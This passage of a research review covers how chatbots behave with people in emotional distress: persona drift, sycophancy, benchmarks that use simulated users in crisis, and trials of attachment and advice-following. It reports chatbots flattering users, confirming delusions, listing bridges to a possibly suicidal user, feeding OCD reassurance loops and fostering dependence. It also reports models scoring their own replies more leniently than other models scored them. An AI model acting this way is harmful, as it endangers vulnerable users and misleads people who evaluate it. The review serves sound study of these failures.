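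*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) measured drift in an assistant for older adults. During mental health check-ins, drift peaked at 20% of the assistant's turns, about three-quarters of the way through. It peaked at 38% in sessions on physical wellness and never rose above 6% in sessions called "Exploring Your Past". So personal subjects do not always cause the most drift, and the assistant's task may matter as much as the emotion in the conversation.

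OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", in a statement quoted in First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots*. This is a serious limitation for emotional support, because people in distress may talk for hours.

### What changes between sessions and versions

A chatbot's behavior can also change between conversations, and stored memories are one cause. Suppose a woman complains one night that her ex-husband is controlling, and the software saves this as a fact. When she asks about sharing custody a month later, the chatbot starts from that description. If the software does not supply the note, the chatbot may answer the same question differently. OpenAI says that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect.

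Hidden instructions can change a chatbot's manner within hours, as OpenAI's Sunday-night repair showed. They can also do harm by making it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm, without retraining them, and errors rose by as much as 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama when users stated wrong beliefs. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with training, but any developer can write such an instruction in a minute.

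An application can also route some messages to a different model, perhaps a cheaper one for easy questions or a more cautious one for sensitive subjects. The user might then notice a sudden change of tone just after mentioning something painful, even though neither model had changed.

Retraining changes a chatbot's character most deeply, because it alters the model itself. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, all under the same name and focused on personality and helpfulness. Each update combined many small adjustments, and their joint effect could surprise both OpenAI and its users. OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

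Researchers would need a record of which model, instructions and memories produced each reply to tell these causes apart, and only the provider has that record. Experiments on models that lack a product's instructions and memory test only part of what its users encounter.

### Wei's types of drift

The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei uses "drift" more broadly, to cover changes in the user as well as the chatbot. In *When AI Feels Real* (2026), she summarises a framework called "Cascades of Drift", which divides eight types of drift into three groups. Conversational, relational and temporal drift arise in the interaction. Identity, reality testing and epistemic drift occur as the conversations become part of how the person sees themselves and the world. Autonomy and moral drift affect decisions.

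Some types of drift are easy to recognise. Relational drift is the change from treating a chatbot as a tool to treating it as a partner and then as an authority. Temporal drift is losing track of time. Reality testing drift is taking the chatbot's replies as confirmation instead of checking them elsewhere. Others overlap, and it isn't obvious how a researcher would tell epistemic drift from reality testing drift in a transcript.

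| Type | Closest measurement |
|---|---|
| Conversational | Experiments follow models' replies turn by turn |
| Relational | Phang and colleagues tracked emotional use over time among heavy voice users |
| Temporal | No direct measurement |
| Identity | No direct measurement |
| Reality testing | Sharma and colleagues rated single conversations for distorted beliefs |
| Epistemic | The same ratings, if the type is distinct at all |
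| Autonomy | Sharma and colleagues rated single conversations for distorted actions and deference to the chatbot |
| Moral | Sharma and colleagues rated single conversations for distorted value judgements |

Conversational drift has by far the best evidence. Besides the experiments above, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* found that worrying replies became more common as conversations with simulated users went on. On autonomy, Sharma and colleagues found people who called Claude "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for basic decisions. These conversations show that people had handed over their judgement, but not whether they did so gradually.

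Wei's ordering, from interaction to inner life to decisions, is also untested. It may describe some people well, but others may already hold a false belief before they open the app. A short experiment on a model cannot confirm the later stages, because the timescales differ. A model can move along the Assistant Axis within 15 turns, whereas the clinical argument in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* is about a minority of users who seem to change over days or weeks.

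### A stable persona can still flatter

Capping and similar methods keep a model close to its trained persona, which helps only if that persona is sound. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew was sycophantic even without a long conversation, so these methods would have preserved its flattery.

The default persona may even lean towards agreement. When Lu and colleagues pushed models without assistant training towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as friendly, kind and helpful. These traits are close to the warmth that increased sycophancy in the Oxford experiment. But a steadier persona did reduce flattery in one of the staged conversations. Without the cap, Qwen told a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind," but with the cap its reply was more measured. The cap helped there because Qwen's default persona was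 less sycophantic than the one it had moved into.

It matters, then, which part of a chatbot stays the same. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) distinguishes a chatbot's voice (its tone and manner) from the positions it takes, and points out that a model may reverse a position to avoid friction without acknowledging the change. For example, two partners might separately describe the same quarrel to a chatbot, and it might tell each of them, in the same gentle tone, that the other is to blame. A test that compared only tone would rate the chatbot as perfectly consistent. Comparing the two verdicts would reveal the flattery, although a chatbot that gave both partners the same verdict could still be wrong about the quarrel.

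## Tests with simulated users in distress

Researchers can safely test how a chatbot responds to someone in a mental health crisis by simulating that person. They first write a profile, such as a depressed man who has been cancelling plans and skipping therapy. Either clinicians write his messages in advance, or a second language model plays him and writes them during the conversation. The chatbot replies as it would to any user, and clinicians or a language model then score its replies against a rubric.

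A fixed script gives every chatbot the same messages, which makes comparisons fair, but the simulated user can't react to the chatbot's replies. A language model playing the user can argue, hesitate or open up in response, but each chatbot then has a somewhat different conversation.

### What single questions miss

In the simplest tests, researchers send one message and score one reply. HealthDay's *chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None gave a direct answer to any very high-risk question, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk ones. But the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the levels in between. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used 112 short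 case descriptions to test how well chatbots judge urgency.

In 2025, Moore and colleagues compared replies from GPT-4o and other models with clinical guidelines. According to Digital Health Insights, the models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and made dangerous or inappropriate statements to people with delusions. Several listed specific bridges instead of recognising a possible suicide risk.

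Tests like these catch blatant errors, but many people reveal a problem in pieces. Someone may mention a sleepless week in one message and a plan to quit their job four messages later. Each reply can be reasonable by itself, and the danger may be clear only to someone who reads the whole conversation. Repetition can also cause harm, because reassuring a person ten times is very different from reassuring them once.

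Long conversations also give a chatbot more chances to fail. In *DistressBench*, a set of tests from the company Scale AI (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), trained testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one Gemini model. Eighteen contained at least one serious failure, most often sycophancy towards a user in crisis. The testers were trying to make the model fail, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary users.

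### 810 conversations with nine chatbots

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, a system that automatically runs conversations between chatbots and simulated users in distress. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 7 August 2026, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

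The researchers gave the simulated users symptoms of depression, psychosis, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), or an insecure attachment style, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. They combined each of these with six aims:

- getting the chatbot to confirm a distorted belief
- getting reassurance that lets the user avoid something
- making the chatbot their main emotional support
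- playing down symptoms
- getting support for a risky action
- treating an extreme state as admirable

This produced 30 profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each one three times with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, making 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Sonnet was instructed to steer the chatbot towards a failure without revealing that aim, and never to ask for methods of self-harm or violence. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation on 13 scales, including sycophancy, dependence and response to self-harm. The main scale, for concerning behaviour, ran from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

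The chatbots behaved worst with users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. Scores for concerning behavior were high when users glorified their condition, sought to depend on the chatbot or wanted support for a risky plan, and lowest when they wanted reassurance. Simulated users without a mental health problem received less concerning replies even when they had the same six aims.

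Failures were common under this pressure. In 518 of the 720 conversations with eight of the chatbots, at least one reply before the final exchange scored 7 or more. With the ninth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this happened in only two of 90. But Sonnet 4.5 also scored the individual exchanges, including its own. In a separate check, models rated their own replies 0.9 points less concerning, on average, than other models rated them.

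The researchers therefore tested Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 as both the simulated user and the judge, and its average score for whole conversations rose from 1.02 to 1.9. They point out that this is still better than the 3.02 scored by GPT-5, the next best chatbot, but GPT-5 got that score in the original set-up, with Claude models as user and judge. A fair comparison would test all nine chatbots in both set-ups.

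Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, especially with mania and psychosis, perhaps partly because the simulated user kept pushing. To test the cause, the researchers went back to the first reply to score 7 or more in a conversation. When they replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one, the chatbot's reply became much less concerning. When they instead kept the user's message and replaced the bad reply with a safer one, the chatbot's replies over the next five exchanges scored about 0.4 points lower than they would have otherwise. One bad reply therefore makes later ones slightly worse, but the user's latest message seems to matter more, as Lu and colleagues found for persona drift.

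### When support feeds the disorder

Weilnhammer and colleagues call the main pattern they found a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. In this loop, a reply that would help most people strengthens the process that keeps a particular disorder going. The person then returns with more of the same, and the chatbot responds in the same way.

Suppose a woman with OCD asks a chatbot whether she turned off the stove. She has already checked it, and she describes the position of the knob. The chatbot tells her that the stove is off and she is safe. That would settle the matter for most people, but her relief lasts only a few minutes, until she wonders whether her sleeve brushed the knob. She asks again, and the chatbot reassures her again, though it has no new information. Each reply is kind and probably true, but because each one brings relief, by the fifth round asking the chatbot has become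 another way of checking and part of her compulsion, and she gets no practice at leaving a doubt unresolved.

A better reply would acknowledge her fear, point out that she has already asked, and gently decline to give another guarantee. It might also mention exposure and response prevention, a treatment in which people face what they fear without performing the ritual. The chatbot usually isn't told that a user has OCD, so it would have to detect the repetition.

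This example shows the mechanism clearly, but the chatbots handled OCD relatively well. They did worse when these users wanted help organising their rituals or relied on the chatbot to calm them. Mania was harder for the chatbots to handle. Encouragement that might help a nervous entrepreneur could push a man who has barely slept for days to bet his savings on a new business. Dependence and avoidance were more typical of conversations about depression, OCD and insecure attachment, while chatbots more often supported harm to other people in conversations involving mania and psychosis.

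### Recognising a crisis and referring people to help

Nix reported in TIME (*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, October 2026) that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. The DistressBench results, published the same month, support a milder version of that claim.

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. A model drafted criteria for a good reply to each conversation, and clinicians rewrote most of the criteria and weighted each from 1 to 20. A reply's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. For example, if the criteria are naming a crisis line (18 points), acknowledging the user's pain (12) and recognising the risk (10), a reply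 that meets only the last two scores 22 out of 40, or 55%. Three model judges read the whole conversation but score only the final reply, voting on whether it meets each criterion.

Rein and colleagues tested 25 models. The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria overall. It scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content and 98.2% on avoiding preachiness, but 70.3% on directing users to suitable help and 46.0% on giving them practical steps to reduce their distress. Its only lower score was for stating that it was not a clinician.

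When models met every criterion for recognising a crisis, they missed at least one criterion about resources 35.3% of the time. A reply could miss a criterion and still offer help, for example by recommending a therapist when the clinicians had asked for a particular crisis line. The researchers examined 200 of the conversations with a missed resource criterion. They found that 94.5% included some encouragement to contact another person or service, 77% named a crisis line or emergency service, and 5.5% offered no route to human help. If the sample is typical, models offered no such route in about 2% of the conversations in which they had recognised the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%).

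Recognition was also less reliable than TIME's summary suggests. Models met every recognition criterion in about 68% of the conversations that could be scored on both recognition and resources. In some of the others, the model may have responded to the danger without naming it, and the clinicians disagreed about whether that was enough.

The models were probably capable of making the referrals they left out. In a blind comparison, they usually chose their own reply over one that met the criterion they had missed. When shown the criterion, they nearly always identified the reply that met it. Companies could therefore probably train their models to meet these criteria, although clinicians may not agree that every such conversation needs a crisis number.

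*VERA-MH* (Bentley, Gieringer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of responses to suicide risk, developed at the mental health company Spring Health, in which a language model plays the user. Rein and colleagues cite results that point to the same weakness, with none of ten general-purpose models scoring above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care. VERA-MH bases each rating on the most serious lapse in a conversation, whereas DistressBench gives credit for everything a reply does well, which may explain why the VERA-MH scores are so much lower.

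### Newer models compared with older ones

The table shows DistressBench scores for some widely used models. The researchers did not test GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

| Model | Weighted criteria met |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 88.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 73.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 71.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 69.4% |
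| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 68.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 41.2% |

Muse Spark 1.2 came first partly because its replies are long. Its median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. After the researchers adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes space. But someone in acute distress may not read 747 words, and VERA-MH gives lower scores to replies that present resources in an overwhelming way.

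Newer models are not always better. In SIM-VAIL, newer versions generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. In DistressBench, Muse Spark 1.3 did worse than 1.2. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5, but mainly because Fable 5 more often returned an empty reply, which counted as zero. In the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5 scored 74.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 72.6%.

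The models in DistressBench rarely wrote anything harmful or shaming, which suggests that the blatant errors Moore and colleagues found have become less common. But the two studies used different questions, so comparing them cannot show how much models have improved.

According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company Mpathic tested models in 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 exchanges long, and ran a separate test on eating disorders. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than indirect signs of an eating disorder, such as a user presenting disordered eating as fitness or discipline. In a test of 29 chatbots reported by Scienceline (2026), 24 were intended for mental health care, and these specialised products also responded poorly to suicidal messages.

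### Repeated runs and model judges

A model's average score changes little when researchers repeat a test, even though its wording changes. Rein and colleagues ran every model three times on all 718 conversations, and no model's overall score varied by more than 1.3 percentage points. Claude Fable 5's wording differed between runs in every conversation it answered.

Single conversations are less predictable. In SIM-VAIL, about three-quarters of the variation in scores came from differences between combinations of profile and chatbot, and the rest came from repeated runs of the same combination. One good conversation is therefore weak evidence that the next will go well. A rare failure would probably not show up even in 90 conversations.

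Model judges agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other, but this is a weak standard when clinicians disagree. For SIM-VAIL, 27 doctors rated how concerning the chatbot's reply was in individual exchanges. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the model judge's and at 0.41 with one another's. Most did not give their specialty, and none of those who did was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who rated whole conversations agreed more closely with the judge (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but he was the study's lead author.

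Agreement is higher when the questions are more specific. In DistressBench, the judges decided whether a reply met each criterion. Their agreement with clinicians was 0.73, compared with 0.64 among the clinicians, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found even closer agreement for VERA-MH. On a similar scale, agreement was 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' consensus, and 0.77 among the clinicians. Spring Health employed all six clinicians and trained them to use its rubric, so outside clinicians might agree less.

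A judge can apply a rubric accurately even if the rubric is a poor measure of quality. In DistressBench, replies that clinicians would have sent to a user met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for replies they would not have sent. The gap is small, and the clinicians barely agreed with one another about which replies they would send. A high score therefore shows that a reply meets the rubric's criteria, but not necessarily that clinicians would consider it good care.

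### Realism and access

How realistic simulated users seem depends partly on how much of the conversation one reads. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study rated 80% of the users' messages as broadly plausible or genuine, but they saw only one exchange at a time. Spring Health's clinicians read whole VERA-MH conversations and gave them mixed ratings for realism. A single message can sound natural even if few people would keep pressing the same point for ten exchanges. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a newer test in which experts review the scenarios and simulated conversations as well as the judge's verdicts.

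The researchers also tested the models through developer interfaces, without the memory, hidden instructions and extra safeguards of the consumer apps. Those features could make the apps safer or riskier than the models tested.

In DistressBench, 7.5% of Claude Fable 5's final replies were empty. The researchers attribute this to a content filter somewhere in the service through which they reached the model. The filter blocked 34.2% of replies in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. A person using the Claude app might never encounter this filter, so the result may not apply to them. If they did encounter it, they would get no reply while becoming more upset.

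### From a bad reply to a harmed person

Simulated users can't be harmed, so these tests measure only what a chatbot writes. A real person may ignore a bad reply, close the app or call a friend, and may come to harm even after a good reply. Some people may act on a reply that the judge considered only mildly concerning, because it confirmed a decision they were close to making.

Researchers also can't estimate how many people receive bad replies by multiplying a failure rate from these tests by the number of people who use chatbots. SIM-VAIL's simulated users were trying to draw out bad replies, and its 30 profiles appeared equally often, whereas mania and psychosis are much rarer among real users than everyday worries. To estimate how often people receive such replies, researchers could apply the same judge to a random sample of real conversations.

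## Experiments that assign people to chatbots for weeks

Several teams have studied how a chatbot's replies affect people over time by assigning participants to different chatbots, or to different ways of using one, and following them for up to six weeks. Most participants were members of the public, not patients. The researchers measured outcomes such as loneliness, attachment to the chatbot, and satisfaction with friends and family.

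Random assignment shows the effect only of what the researchers assigned, and not of anything the participants chose for themselves.

### Why heavy use and loneliness go together

That limit matters for a four-week trial from 2025 by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in how the chatbot communicated (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and in the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

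Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whichever group they were in.

This second result does not show that heavy use harmed participants, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, and the breakup makes him lonelier and leads him to talk to the chatbot every night. Adjusting for his loneliness on the first day would not account for the breakup, since he wasn't lonely then. The same caution applies to the finding that participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for example by giving a random half of the participants a daily limit.

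The first result is also limited because every group talked to a chatbot. If four weeks of use had made everyone slightly lonelier, the groups would still have looked alike.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 American adults that tested whether a chatbot's flattery changes how people feel about the humans in their lives. The team, from Oxford, Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute, includes the three researchers who trained models to be warm.

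Participants in the first three studies had at most one conversation with a chatbot. In the first, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want when discussing a personal situation. They valued both understanding and care (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher on both kinds of support and, to a lesser extent, on making them feel certain about what to do next, but no higher on practical advice. In the third, 592 people had the same kind of conversation and then imagined raising the matter with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already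 talked about it enough (d = 0.26).

The fourth study lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people, recruited to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

- a sycophantic chatbot, which agreed with users and supported their views
- a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking a side
- a challenging chatbot, which questioned users' views and gave counterarguments
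- no chatbot

All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. People in those groups had 12 conversations, choosing from 16 topics. Each topic involved something possibly unwise that they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

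| Outcome | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real social contact | Lower: 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale | 0.20 |
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | Smaller by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| How much better understood they felt by people than by the chatbot | 0.13 points against 0.56 | 0.25 |
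| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

These effects are small. With a d of 0.20, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had made no difference.

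The result on satisfaction is also less secure than the paper's title implies. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance, but only as an exploratory measure. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for advice from the chatbot versus other people differed significantly between the two groups. The satisfaction finding needs replication by another team before anyone relies on it.

People without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so they provide no baseline for outcomes that the researchers tracked weekly, including satisfaction. The 0.19-point difference in satisfaction could mean that the sycophantic chatbot lowered it, that the neutral one raised it, or both. The neutral chatbot also differed from ordinary ChatGPT. GPT-4o tends to affirm people by default, so the researchers added a second step to remove any validating language from its replies. Switching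 from a typical product to a more sycophantic one might therefore have a smaller effect than the study found.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people became less satisfied because the chatbot came close to their friends in making them feel understood. A friend who interrupts, or who has heard the story before, may seem worse by comparison. The researchers' statistical analysis fits this explanation, with the narrower gap between chatbot and friends accounting for about 41% of the effect. But they assigned people to a style of chatbot, not to a level of feeling understood, so the experiment didn't test this explanation, though it is plausible.

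Another possibility is that the chatbot took users' side in quarrels and left them thinking worse of the other person. The researchers tested this with 1,099 more people and found that one sycophantic conversation did not increase blame or make people less able to see the other side, though one conversation may have been too few to show an effect.

### What a single conversation can change

That null result is hard to reconcile with an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, it found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to consider their own role in a conflict. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which a sycophantic conversation made people's political views more extreme.

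Part of the conflict may come from what each team compared. A study that compares a sycophantic chatbot with one that pushes back measures the combined effect of flattery and of missing a challenge. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot for comparison to isolate the effect of flattery. If the missing challenge accounts for most of the combined effect, removing flattery from a chatbot would help less than teaching it to disagree.

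### Whether people choose flattery

In their fifth study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, labelled only as Models A, B and C. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective.

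This suggests that letting people choose a chatbot's personality would not protect most of them from flattery. However, each conversation had only three exchanges, so the choice reflects a first impression, and 45.4% of people preferred one of the other two options.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial for the UK AI Security Institute. After the first conversation, people rated a friendly chatbot 11 points more engaging than a cold one on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because ratings of the friendly chatbot had fallen slightly and ratings of the cold one had risen. A company that trains its chatbot on reactions to single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy its friendliness a month later.

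The appeal of sycophancy may fade more slowly. Throughout the three-week American study, people found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, and they increasingly felt that it understood them.

### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues varied friendliness by changing the model's activations, much as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis. They found a direction, v, along which the replies of Llama 3.1 70B became more relationship-seeking, and added a multiple of it as the model computed each reply:

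h ← h + λv

With λ at 0, the model behaved normally. At +1, it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have personal experiences and acted as if it cared about the relationship. At −1, it was formal and distant. This let the researchers vary friendliness across five levels, like doses of a drug.

They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these levels and asked them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The AISI survey figure of 33% comes from the same people. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British policy debates, using a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. Eighty-nine percent of participants completed the study.

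The relationship-seeking versions made people more attached. People who used them scored about six points higher than those who used the relationship-avoiding versions on a 100-point measure of sadness when conversations ended. They also scored ten points higher on feeling understood and about six points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. These effects were greatest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, around λ = 0.5, and people found the most intense version off-putting. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale. The median for models released in 2025 was 0.28, below that peak, so products could become more habit-forming by becoming slightly friendlier.

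On average, participants became sadder about conversations ending over the month, while they felt less understood. The researchers interpret this as a separation between wanting something and liking it, which psychologists also describe in addiction. But the sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. It also rose with the cold chatbots, and some people may have missed a daily routine.

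At the end, participants could take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. The researchers did not randomly assign people to these two groups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How many people became dependent

Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's ratings over the month and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they called a sign that dependency was forming. That percentage means little on its own. A small rise in one rating and a small fall in the other would be enough to fit the description, and about a quarter of people would fit it if both ratings changed at random.

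The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more showed the pattern. That is a rise from about 21% to 25%, calculated from the reported odds. When the chatbot sought a relationship and the conversations were also personal, one more person showed the pattern for every 11. The pattern is not addiction in the clinical sense, because the researchers measured feelings about the chatbot and not loss of control over its use.

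A smaller study found a much larger rise in attachment. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), led largely by Microsoft researchers, followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked 89 of them to spend at least ten minutes a day talking about personal matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi. The other 60 used the internet and AI as usual. Attachment rose by 33 percentage points among the daily users, and their sense that the chatbot had empathy rose by 26 points.

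Several features of the study could have inflated these numbers. One of the suggested activities was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot, so people who reported attachment may have been following that suggestion. The two groups also answered different questions, with daily users rating their assigned chatbot and the others rating AI in general. About a quarter of participants dropped out, and those who disliked the conversations may have been more likely to leave. Chandra and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it is mainly useful for showing that attachment can appear with commercial products as well as with a specially altered model.

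### Attachment without better health

In the British trial, using a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing) or social health (a combined measure of loneliness and social contact). People felt slightly better immediately after talking to the friendlier versions, but this improvement shrank over the month.

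People who discussed personal matters unexpectedly ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The personal group did about as well as this third group, and the policy group did a little better. The difference may therefore have arisen because the policy conversations helped people, not because the personal ones hurt them. But the researchers did not randomise this comparison, so the policy group's advantage could also come from differences in who took part.

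### Following a chatbot's advice

People may act differently even if they feel no better. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite the trial for a figure of "up to 79%", but 75.6% is the average for the whole group that discussed a problem.

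In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Much of the headline figure may therefore reflect people's general readiness to try a suggestion, or to say they did. The 16-point difference between the groups is a better measure of how much more the chatbot influenced people on personal problems than on hobbies. That influence did not depend on the stakes. More than 60% of people said they had followed advice that an AI model rated as high-stakes, meaning that it was consequential, slow to carry out or hard to reverse.

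People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the two groups did not differ in wellbeing. People who had followed the advice had improved more than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of people who followed advice about hobbies. Participants chose whether to follow the advice, just as they chose how heavily to use the chatbot in the MIT and OpenAI trial, so this does not show that following it helped.

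The advice was probably safer than usual, because a filter checked every reply and replaced harmful ones. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message. The trial tested only one filtered conversation per person, so its results may not apply to someone who asks for advice every evening. Luettgau and colleagues also compared one kind of chat with another, so they can't say whether people would have done better or worse by asking a friend.

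### Whether memory strengthens the bond

Unlike many commercial products, the chatbots in the American study kept no record of earlier conversations. The experiments so far give little support for the idea that people feel closer to a chatbot that remembers personal details, such as a sister's name.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third received no information about the person. People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or report disclosing more. Closeness rose from day to day in all three groups. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory had little effect on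 attachment, although it made people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend.

Personalisation had some effect on behaviour. In the DeepMind study, the number of personal details in people's messages grew faster when the chatbot had memory, although these people did not report disclosing more. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 77.7% of people followed the advice when the chatbot had information about them, compared with 73.6% when it did not.

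After five days, people in the DeepMind study were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. People who used the memory version or the version with no information about them had also become less comfortable asking other people, but those whose chatbot used the questionnaire had not. Akbulut and colleagues guess that this is because a program that repeats information from a file feels less like a person. The study had no group without a chatbot to show how answers would have changed after five days of thinking about difficult relationships.

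A few days of summaries are a weak test of memory, though. After a year, a chatbot might have stored details of a user's divorce, medication and worst nights, but nobody has randomly assigned people to use a chatbot with a year of memory.

### Why some trials find effects and others don't

Most of the positive findings are about how attached people feel to the chatbot, how well it seems to understand them and whether they would ask it for advice, while most of the null findings are about their lives in general. We would expect this if chatbots have modest effects. Ten minutes of conversation can easily change how someone rates the chatbot, but a person's loneliness also depends on their work, health, family and neighbours.

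Sample size explains some of the disagreement. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, about 327 people would have used each of the three modes. A simple comparison of two such groups would miss a true effect of 0.20 more than a quarter of the time, even before any correction for testing several outcomes. The American study found an effect of that size on social satisfaction, so the two results are compatible. The trials also tested different changes, such as giving a chatbot a livelier voice or making it agree with everything.

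A chatbot designed to improve wellbeing may do better than one that people simply confide in. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app. After six weeks, its users had more positive emotions than a control group (d = 0.33, up from 0.23 at four weeks), but the app had no effect on negative emotions. People might enjoy their days more without becoming less anxious, and a trial that measured only distress would not detect that.

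The researchers in all these experiments told participants to use a chatbot, and paid most of them. Assigning people makes the groups comparable, but the average result then describes people who might never have chosen to confide in a chatbot. The few who come to rely on one may respond quite differently.

### What a small average can hide

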